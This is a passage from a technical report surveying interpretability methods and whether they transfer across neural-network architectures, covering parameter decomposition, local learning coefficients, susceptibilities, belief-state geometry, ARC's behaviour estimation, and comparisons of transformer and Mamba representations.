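VPD's importance predictor is a transformer that takes the activations entering all 24 matrices as input at once. Based on its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for training the model. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, training the predictor alone took about twice as much compute as training the model. The search for damaging masks adds further passes through the model at every step.

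The same ratio would be impractical for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, though nobody knows whether the predictor has to grow in proportion. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts to reduce compute, much as Christensen and Smith did with their two sentences. The developers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in their forum post. This is a forecast, because the largest language model these studies decomposed on general text has 67 million parameters.

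Each new model also needs tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need to change. The most sensitive are the strength of the importance penalty and the learning rates of the two optimisers. If the penalty is too strong, the parts no longer reproduce the model, and if it is too weak, too many parts are active at once. SPD also sometimes split one mechanism into several spurious parts, which its developers later traced mostly to a small implementation flaw that allowed masks to become negative.

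### Architectures tried so far

Bushnaq and colleagues write that parameter decomposition methods "can readily be applied to any architecture". They mainly contrast these methods with sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which have been hard to use on both attention and MLP layers. VPD, a parameter decomposition method, handles both with one procedure. However, parameter decomposition has been applied to far fewer networks than "any architecture" suggests.

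| Method | Networks decomposed |
|---|---|
| APD | Three toy networks |
| SPD | The same three and two harder toys; a two-layer attention-only transformer; GPT-2 small, on two sentences |
| VPD | Toy networks; a two-layer transformer trained on simple stories; the four-layer transformer |

No one appears to have published a decomposition of a Mamba model, a hybrid or any other non-transformer language model. Bushnaq and colleagues list vision, multimodal and biological models as future work. Nearly all the results come from one group of researchers. The exception is Christensen and Smith, who had to redesign the importance predictor to move from toy networks to transformers.

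Most of the method should carry over to Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, because their layers compute keys, values and queries with weight matrices, which SPD and VPD can split in the usual way. But these layers also have parameters that aren't large matrices, such as the filters of Mamba's short convolution. SPD and VPD would need a new rule for splitting these parameters or have to leave them whole, as SPD does with biases.

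The effect of removing weights can also depend on the kind of layer. Christensen and Smith note that an attention layer with no active query or key parts still attends equally to every token. Removing a gate's weights can be more disruptive. Suppose a recurrent layer keeps a fraction σ(w·x) of its memory at each token, and this fraction is normally close to 1. Removing w sets it to 0.5, so after ten tokens only about 0.1% of a stored value remains. The parts that keep the fraction close to 1 would therefore be important on almost every token, and VPD has trouble separating mechanisms in that situation.

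Mixture-of-experts models are also difficult for VPD. It searches for damaging masks by following gradients, so it could miss masks that cause damage by making a router switch experts.

A first test on a small recurrent network with a known algorithm would take little compute. The GRUs that Csordás and colleagues studied are good candidates because they store the order of symbols in a form that linear probes can't decode, and parameter decomposition doesn't require a network to represent information linearly.

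## Methods derived from theories of learning and prediction

Some methods, unlike parameter decomposition, work across architectures because they are based on a theory about any system that learns or predicts, whatever operations it uses. Researchers can use such a theory to decide what to look for in a network with an unfamiliar architecture. But its theorems are usually about an idealised learner, so researchers still have to check whether real networks behave the same way.

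### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings compute the same function. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all the settings and gives more to those that fit the data better. Neural networks have many equivalent settings. For instance, if two weights affect the output only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged.

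The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters around a trained solution w\*. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined it through V(ε), the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w\*. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. Some networks need an extra logarithmic factor.

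Consider a network with one parameter w and a loss threshold of 0.0001. If the loss is w², it stays below the threshold for w between −0.01 and 0.01, a range of width 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, it stays below the threshold for w between −0.1 and 0.1, a range of width 0.2.

| Threshold | Width if the loss is w² | Width if the loss is w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

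Dividing the threshold by 10,000 divides the width by 100 for w² and by 10 for w⁴, so λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ, and a network whose d parameters are all fully constrained has λ = d/2. The second derivative, the usual measure of curvature, is zero both at the minimum of w⁴ and for an unused parameter, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

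The theory predicts that a Bayesian learner with n training examples will concentrate on the region with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ log n

where L is the loss there. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.3 and an LLC of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.2 and an LLC of 15. With 100 examples, they score about 53 and 89, so the learner prefers the simple solution. With 1,000 examples, they score about 335 and 304, and the preference reverses. If ordinary training behaves similarly, a network should learn in stages, and its LLC should change between them.

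### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Mathematicians know the exact coefficient for only a few kinds of network, including deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear step. For three-layer networks with a broad class of activation functions, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only an upper bound. Lau and colleagues therefore estimated the LLC from the loss at randomly sampled settings near w\*:

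λ̂ = nβ[mean L(w) − L(w\*)]

They sampled each setting w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²)

Here β is 1/log n, and γ keeps the samples near w\*. In the one-parameter examples, if γ is negligible, the average loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4. The sampler is usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes small gradient steps and adds random noise to each one.

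This procedure needs only the parameters, some data and the gradient of the loss. Lau and colleagues applied it to deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the estimates closely matched the known values. They also applied it to transformers and to the convolutional network ResNet18. On ResNet18, higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower LLCs and better test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to almost zero in most runs. The true values for ResNet18 are unknown, so only comparisons between these estimates are informative.

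### Detecting stages of training

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the LLC while training a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. The paper used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages, then looked for changes in the model in each.

| Training steps | What changed |
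|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer phrases and began to use token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no major change |

Training runs with other random seeds had similar stages. A small transformer trained on linear regression problems also had five stages, and ordinary curvature statistics did not show clear boundaries between them.

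This could help someone studying a new architecture, because the LLC can indicate when something changed before anyone knows what to look for. Identifying what changed requires other tools, and several of the measures used in this study were specific to attention heads. The LLC fell during the third stage while the loss continued to improve. Hoogland and colleagues say existing theories of development don't account for such decreases.

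A larger gap is that the theory describes Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by gradient descent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory to reinforcement learning, calls the connection to stagewise gradient descent conjectural.

### Susceptibilities

The LLC gives one number for a network or a component. Susceptibilities instead relate components to patterns in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, defined the susceptibility of a component C to a token y in a context x as

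χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in the overall loss when only C's weights move, ℓ is the loss on that token, and L is the average loss. The covariance is over parameter settings sampled near w\*, as for the LLC. Influence functions estimate how extra weight on an example would change an output, and a susceptibility estimates how it would change the behaviour of a component.

Suppose two sampled settings give φ values of 0.1 and 0.3, and values of ℓ − L of 0.2 and 0.6. The average product is 0.10 and the product of the averages is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so χ = 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02. The changes that damage the component also make this token harder to predict, so the component probably helps to predict it. A positive χ would suggest that the component makes the token harder to predict. In practice, Baker and colleagues interpreted the sign after subtracting each component's average.

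They collected these values for many tokens at every attention head in a 3-million-parameter transformer and looked for the main patterns in the table. The patterns separated the induction heads from heads that predict common phrases. But one pattern explained 99.1% of the variation in the second layer, so the distinctions between heads there depended on the remaining 0.9%.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context on the smallest Pythia model (14 million parameters). They found 510 clusters of tokens to which the model's heads responded similarly, such as variable names in mathematics or the full stops in "U.S.". About half matched features from sparse autoencoders trained on a different model, Pythia-70M, so the match is better evidence of patterns that both models learned than of a shared mechanism.

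Changing the training data gives a stronger test. *Patterning* (2026) reports that reweighting the data according to susceptibilities made the induction circuit in a small language model form earlier or later. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn this rule more easily from grids with fewer occupied squares. When the researchers retrained it on data with more of these sparse grids, it learned the rule faster.

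These experiments all used transformers, but the definition would work for any set of weights in any network. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies susceptibilities to reward models, which score other models' answers during training.

### Doubts about the estimator on large models

Both the LLC and susceptibilities depend on a sampler that nobody has proved will work on neural networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) showed in *From Global to Local* that the usual convergence proofs make assumptions that are false even for deep linear networks. They compared five samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million parameters. A version of SGLD that adapts its step size for each parameter gave good estimates over a wider range of settings than plain SGLD. It also failed more obviously when the steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values.

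The exact LLC is not known for larger models, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested the estimates indirectly on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. If the data constrain a network tightly, rounding its weights should damage it more. Over a large part of training, the LLC estimate rose almost linearly with the number of rounding levels needed to keep the rise in loss below 0.5. This suggests that the estimates track something real, but Urdshals and colleagues say that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

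Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that SGLD under standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the solution they were meant to measure. Keeping the samples close enough to the trained weights to preserve the predictions made the samples almost independent of the data.

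Ji and colleagues instead restricted the samples to a region where the model's predictions on a bracket-matching task stayed nearly the same. Within that region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the next correction was typically about 0.03% of the estimate. The estimate also kept growing as they increased the weight on the loss, so they didn't find a single value that could serve as the coefficient. The distinction between w² and w⁴ is one of the main reasons to prefer the LLC to curvature, but in this model it made very little difference at the scale they could measure.

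Across the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs, the rank correlation between a component's estimated LLC and the effect of removing it was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. For now, I would use changes in the LLC to decide when to look more closely at a network, and I wouldn't rely on the LLC's absolute value.

### Belief states

Another theory describes what a good predictor must track. Suppose a hidden process moves between states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be certain of the state, but can assign a probability to each state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, and they contain everything from the past that helps predict future symbols. A network that predicts the symbols optimally should therefore represent the belief state in some form.

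One such process, Mess3, has three states and three symbols, both labelled A, B and C. With the settings in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol for its new state with probability 0.85 and each other symbol with probability 0.075. If η is the row of probabilities for the three states, the update after seeing symbol x is

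η ← ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

where T(x) contains the probability of each move together with the emission of x.

| Symbols seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The three probabilities add up to one, so each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Plotting the belief states for all possible sequences gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Researchers can plot this fractal before they look inside any network, so it gives them a detailed prediction to test.

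### Looking for belief states in trained networks

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict symbols from Mess3. They recorded its final residual-stream vectors h for many sequences and fitted a matrix M and a vector c to make Mh + c as close as possible to the correct belief states. The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal, although training never gave the network the states or their probabilities.

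A weakness of Mess3 as a test is that the next-symbol probabilities alone determine the belief state. The probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state A, and the same holds for B and C. Finding a linear code for the probabilities themselves is still non-trivial, because the network's output layer uses their logarithms.

Shai and colleagues also used a process that avoids this weakness. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. The transformer distinguished belief states that gave the same next-symbol probabilities, with the information spread over several layers.

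The theory doesn't depend on attention, and *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the same kind of geometry in simple recurrent networks, GRUs and transformers. The tests covered Mess3 and three other processes, some of which can be described more compactly with the mathematics of quantum theory than with ordinary probabilities. Linear maps recovered the compact description with less error from the trained recurrent networks than from networks with random weights. This is one of the clearest cases of a finding that transfers between architectures, because the theory predicted the same structure for all of them.

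The comparison with random networks matters here because a linear map can fit a two-dimensional target by chance. The theory doesn't require a linear code, so a linear fit could miss a belief state stored the way Csordás and colleagues' small GRUs stored symbols.

### Belief states in language models

No one can write down the hidden process behind ordinary text, so researchers can't calculate the correct belief states for a language model reading it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) avoids this problem by putting symbols from known processes into the prompts of open language models. A linear map recovered the belief states from the residual stream, and changing this part of the activations changed the predictions. This change in predictions might come entirely from the part of the belief state that determines the next symbol, and the experiment used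 only fairly predictable processes.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for similar shapes in a language model without specifying the process in advance. It grouped sparse autoencoder features and looked for groups whose activations filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Such a shape can appear even if each feature just covers a different range of some ordinary variable. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

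Real text presumably involves many hidden variables, and the number of joint states grows quickly with their number. Five independent processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a general belief over the joint states takes 242 numbers. Storing a separate belief for each process takes only 10. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers tend to store separate beliefs. This makes the approach more plausible for larger models.

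Even a perfect match would leave much of the network unexplained. The theory specifies what information an optimal predictor needs, but not how the network calculates it. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) adds that the theory doesn't predict how a network will generalise to sequences held out of training, and bases its hypothesis about this on features of the transformer architecture.

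### Estimating average behaviour from the parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is trying to predict a network's average output without running it on sample inputs. ARC wants a procedure that works for any architecture. Given the network's parameters and a precise description of the inputs, its estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. For a trained network, the procedure may also use an explanation of how that network works. Researchers can then judge the explanation by how accurate the estimate is, without having to understand it.

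This would be useful partly because sampling is bad at finding rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous on one input in 10 million, a test with a million random inputs has only about a 10% chance of including such an input.

The small network from the start of the report shows how the calculation can work. It computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) and y = 0.5h₁ + h₂. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂ are also normal with mean 0, and their standard deviations are √2 and √5. The average of max(0, z) for a normal variable z with mean 0 and standard deviation s is s/√(2π), so h₁ averages 0.564, h₂ averages 0.892, and y averages 1.174. This calculation is exact, while an estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.13.

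Adding a layer makes the problem much harder. Suppose the next unit computes max(0, h₁ − h₂), whose true average is 0.434. Treating h₁ and h₂ as independent normal variables gives 0.466. Accounting for their correlation but still treating their difference as normal gives 0.520. The first estimate was closer because the errors from its two false assumptions, independence and normality, partly cancelled out. A better estimate needs more detail about the distribution, and the amount of detail grows quickly. A layer with 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million variances and covariances, and about 11 billion of the corresponding three-way terms.

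ARC researchers have shown, by proof and experiment, that for wide MLPs with random weights they can do this more efficiently than by sampling. Random weights make the problem easier because the activations in a wide layer are then nearly normally distributed and only weakly related. Training creates the relationships between activations that an explanation has to capture.

Results on trained networks are much more limited. In 2024, ARC's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs in transformers with one, two and four layers. Methods that modelled the distribution of activations did better than plain sampling. But importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for this bias, did better still.

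In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The largest model that ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they couldn't fully explain a 432-parameter recurrent network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. The models in AlgZoo are millions of times smaller than those in ordinary use.

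The general goal also depends on an open question in mathematics, which is whether some networks behave in a striking way for no reason short enough to write down. No explanation could help with such networks. ARC researchers have proposed a formal conjecture that would rule out certain coincidences of this kind, but nobody has proved it. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which is easy to give for random numbers but very hard to give for the text people send to a chatbot.

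### Selection theorems

A selection theorem states which structures training or some other selection process must produce in a given class of environments. In *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes using such theorems to carry knowledge between architectures. A researcher who found a circuit in one network would use a theorem to identify the feature of the environment that made the circuit useful, then predict what structure that feature should produce in another network. Wentworth argues that without something like this, researchers lose most of what they have learned whenever a new architecture becomes popular.

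Wentworth also acknowledges that the necessary theorems don't yet exist. A commenter pointed out that such theorems would require a way to describe the environment's structure, which is a large part of what people use neural networks to discover. Wentworth agreed, and gave this as the reason for working on a theory of abstraction first.

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that any agent that performs well enough under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their proof applies to any architecture because it recovers the model from the agent's decisions. It doesn't show where the model is inside the network or what form it takes.

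Wentworth and David Lorell have proved results about when two systems must share a concept. Consider many rolls of a biased die. Once someone knows the bias, earlier rolls don't help predict later ones, and any large batch of rolls is enough to estimate the bias. Under conditions like these, any other variable that makes the rolls independent must also determine the bias, at least approximately. The theorem applies to variables in a probabilistic model. It doesn't prove that a network trained on the rolls will represent such a variable, or that a probe could find it.

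## Comparing what different architectures learn

Belief-state theory predicts what a network should represent, so researchers can check the prediction on any architecture. Most findings about transformers come with no such prediction, so to find out whether one holds in another architecture, researchers have to compare networks directly, usually by running them on the same inputs and measuring how similar their activations are. The similarity score is hard to interpret without reference points, because two transformers trained from different random seeds also differ, and unrelated networks can look similar by chance.

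Universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits.

### Similarity of representations

Two networks can store the same information in different coordinates, so comparing their activations number by number doesn't work. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares which inputs each network treats as similar. Let X be a table with one row of activations per input from the first network, and Y the same for the second, with each column's average subtracted. Linear CKA is

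CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if one table is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. It is 0 if no activation in one network correlates with any in the other.

In this example, the first activation is the same in both networks and the second activations are uncorrelated:

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 |
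|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| 2 | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| 3 | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
| 4 | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

Suppose two networks each have two activations. The first is the same in both networks, and the second activations are uncorrelated with it and with each other. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two sets of activations are, gives 0.9999 because the first activation has ten times the standard deviation of the second and dominates the score. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally, lowers the score to 0.5. CKA doesn't measure which directions matter to the network.

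Mutual nearest neighbours is a simpler measure. For each input, the researcher lists the k inputs with the closest activations in each network, then calculates the share of inputs that appear on both lists. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are. Neither measure shows whether a network uses the information it represents.

Chance raises CKA much more than it raises neighbour overlap. If two networks of width d had independent random activations, their CKA on n inputs would be about d/(n + d), or 0.8 for a width of 4,096 and 1,024 inputs. The expected overlap between their lists of 10 nearest neighbours would be about 0.01. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this chance similarity makes wider networks look more alike. Reporting the highest score across all pairs of layers also inflates the scores of deeper networks.

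Their correction is to shuffle how inputs are paired between the two networks, using the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat the whole comparison many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated version of a raw score s is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative. With τ = 0.8, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

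In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training objective or type of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it is true, findings about what one capable network represents should increasingly apply to others.

Their best-known evidence comes from comparing image networks with language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. The more capable a language model was, the more its nearest neighbours matched those in the image networks. Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs of models. CKA correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after it, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close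 together, but not on exact distances or overall geometry.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the neighbour result shows only coarse agreement. In a set of 1,024 items, two networks may both match one car with another because the set contains few cars. With millions of items, the image network's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a car of the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between lists of 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when the lists grew with the set, to 1% of all items. Pairs of networks trained on the same type of data did not show the same decline. Better language models had tended to show more agreement, but this trend levelled off for recent ones.

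*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) disputes the conclusion that convergence is only local. CKA depends on numerical similarities while neighbour overlap doesn't, so comparing them mixes this difference with the one between global and local structure. The paper's alternative links all the inputs in each network into one tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks share. This measure of global structure also rose with capability after calibration.

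Requiring the distances to agree weakened the trend both locally and globally. But two related geometries can fail the stricter versions of this requirement. At the middle setting, a link of length 1 in one network and 1.1 in the other counts as less than 0.0001 of a match.

These tests provide little direct evidence about architecture. They compare networks that process different types of data, and the language models that Gröger and colleagues used were all transformers.

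### The geometry of Mamba and transformers

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared Mamba models with transformers of the same size, including Mamba-1.4B with Pythia-1.4B. The transformers' residual streams varied mostly along one direction, while Mamba's variation was spread much more evenly across directions. In the hybrid Jamba2, the main direction became more dominant after each attention layer and less dominant over the Mamba layers that followed.

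This difference in shape had little effect on how easily probes could decode facts. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz limited probes to a few dimensions, the probes needed about the same number in both architectures to decode facts such as a person's occupation. Removing the directions with the most variation also reduced the probes' accuracy by similar amounts in both.

After whitening, CKA between the architectures was low on general text but much higher on sentences expressing the same relation. Sample size could explain part of this gap, because smaller samples raise CKA by chance. The general sample had about 10,000 tokens, and the samples for single relations were probably much smaller. Neighbour overlap is better evidence of similarity, because it was high on the general text, where chance would give only about 0.001.

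Pythia's neighbourhoods already matched Mamba's after about 4% of Pythia's training. A model that early in training lacks many of its later abilities, so a high neighbour score doesn't show that two networks share those abilities. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz examined only the residual stream, so Mamba's recurrent state, where Wang and Reid found concepts missing from the residual stream, could still differ from anything in a transformer.

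### Matching individual features

CKA gives one score for a whole layer and doesn't identify what two networks have in common. *Towards Universality* describes a finer comparison between Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which use the same tokenizer and learned from the same dataset. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They ran both models on one million tokens and recorded each feature's activations. For each Pythia feature i, they then found the Mamba feature j whose activations had the highest correlation with it:

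ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where v is a feature's list of activations over all the tokens. They made the same comparison with a second Pythia model trained from another random seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original model.

| What they compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Second set of SAEs on the same model | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
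| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Neurons instead of features, Pythia against Mamba | near 0 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average score by only 0.02 more than changing the training seed did. But Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many possible matches and may have raised Mamba's score slightly. The result for neurons was near zero, so someone who compared only neurons could have concluded that the two models had nothing in common.

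More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Most of these matches were simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, partly because two features can respond to the same theme but with different strengths on each example. Features that scored below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Matched features also tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 5 usually matched one near Mamba's layer 10. Repeating the comparison with RWKV gave similar but slightly lower scores.

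The reference points did not include networks with random weights. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random transformers also learn features for single words, so some of the closest matches might also appear between two untrained networks. The evidence for shared complex features is more interesting but weaker.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, from September 2026, reports even broader agreement between Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M, classing 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned with a Pythia feature. It compares features from one middle layer of each model on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, recording only whether each feature is active. It measures the overlap between two features by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

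That figure depends on a threshold of 0.35, which the researchers chose after seeing the scores. The best match scored only 0.41, which means that the two features share about 58% of their tokens if they are active equally often. There was also no baseline for unrelated features. The threshold needs one because two independent features that were each active on 55% of tokens would score about 0.38 by chance, although SAE features should be active far less often than that.

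Pythia's dictionary was also more than twice the size of Mamba's, which gave each Mamba feature more chances to find a match. In one pair, the Pythia feature responded to times in tables, while the Mamba feature also responded to hyphens and to slashes in web addresses. The researchers suggest that Mamba's limited memory may cause this mixing, but its smaller dictionary could also have combined concepts that would otherwise have had separate features.

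Matching features by their activations ignores how the features are arranged relative to one another. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired features from two models by correlation, then tested whether features close together in one model had counterparts close together in the other. In the middle layers, the arrangements were much more similar than with random pairings. Lan and colleagues studied only transformers, and they discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or shared no top tokens. Discarding these pairs raised the similarity scores, so the result applies to the better-matched features.

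### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder avoids matching features afterwards by learning one dictionary for several models at once. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the method. For each token, the crosscoder converts the activations h₁ and h₂ from two models into one sparse list of coefficients z. A separate decoder for each model then reconstructs its activations, ĥ₁ = D₁z and ĥ₂ = D₂z, and training reduces

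‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖²

Each feature has a direction in both models, d₁ and d₂. Researchers compare their lengths to estimate how much each model uses the feature:

r = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that the models share the feature, and a value near 0 or 1 suggests that the feature belongs to only one model. For example, lengths of 1 and 3 give 0.75.

A penalty on large coefficients can make shared features look specific to one model. When two models differ substantially, the opposite error, classing model-specific features as shared, is more likely. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one and classed 18,940 features as shared, but many of these had almost unrelated directions in the two models. The researchers concluded that the method overestimates sharing. However, if the models were trained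 separately, they could represent the same concept in different coordinates, so unrelated directions are only weak evidence for this conclusion.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes one way to reduce the bias towards shared features. The method reserves 10% of the dictionary for features with the same direction in both models and penalises their activity less, which leaves more of the other 90% for differences. This requires the two models to have compatible coordinates. *SharedSAE* (2026) learns one dictionary for several language models and fits new models to it. If this worked on new architectures, researchers could reuse their descriptions of features. But even if a joint dictionary describes two models well with one list of coefficients, the models may compute those coefficients in different ways.

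### The induction circuit in Mamba

*Towards Universality* also compared a circuit. The paper studied how Mamba, given random sequences of the form A, B, …, A, predicted that B would come next. It used path patching, a form of activation patching that limits which routes a change can take through the network.

Patching the recurrent state in layer 17 lowered the score for B by between 8.1 and 10.2, whether the two copies of A were 8 or 128 tokens apart. No other layer had an effect larger than about 2.2. The researchers then patched the input to this state at different tokens. Changing it at A or B had almost no effect, but changing it at the token after B lowered the score by at least 9.1.

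In a transformer, one attention head copies information about A to B's position, and an induction head later finds it there. Mamba's short convolution instead combines A and B at the token after B, where both enter the recurrent state. The two models use the same general algorithm, but the information appears one token later in Mamba, so someone who looked for it at B would have missed it. The researchers saw the same delay when Mamba had to work out who received a gift, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found it independently in a larger Mamba model.

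Similar activations can also result from different computations. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that a transformer and a Mamba model trained on a process with five hidden states both formed five activation clusters, one per state. The transformer formed them by matching queries with keys, and Mamba by controlling what entered its recurrent state. Comparing only the final activations would miss this difference.

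### Fixed points in older recurrent networks

Networks can also share a computation even when their geometry differs. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered four recurrent architectures, including the LSTM and GRU, and varied in size, activation function and random seed.

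They looked for fixed points, states that the network's update rule leaves unchanged. For example, a memory that holds one number and updates it by h ← tanh(2h) when there is no input has fixed points at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. A state of 0.3 moves to 0.54, then 0.79, and settles at 0.96, while a negative state settles at −0.96. The two outer points are stable and can store one bit. Another network might store the bit at −0.5 and 0.5 but have the same arrangement of two stable points with an unstable one between them.

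In one task, the networks had to remember three bits. A typical solution had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, and unstable points that directed the state towards them. The researchers turned each network's fixed points into a graph of how the state moved between them. These graphs were very similar across all four designs once the researchers excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up fewer than 10% of the total.

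CKA and a related measure, SVCCA, instead grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. In some cases, a trained network scored as more similar to an untrained network of the same design than to a trained one of another design. A low similarity score is therefore not reliable evidence that two architectures solve a task differently.

The fixed-point finding may not extend to newer recurrent designs. With the same input at every step, a Mamba-2 layer with α = 0.9 settles at 10vkᵀ regardless of its initial state. Unlike the older networks, it therefore can't store different memories at separate stable fixed points. A transformer has no fixed-size state that it updates in this way, so the analysis would need a different starting point.

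### Testing for a shared algorithm

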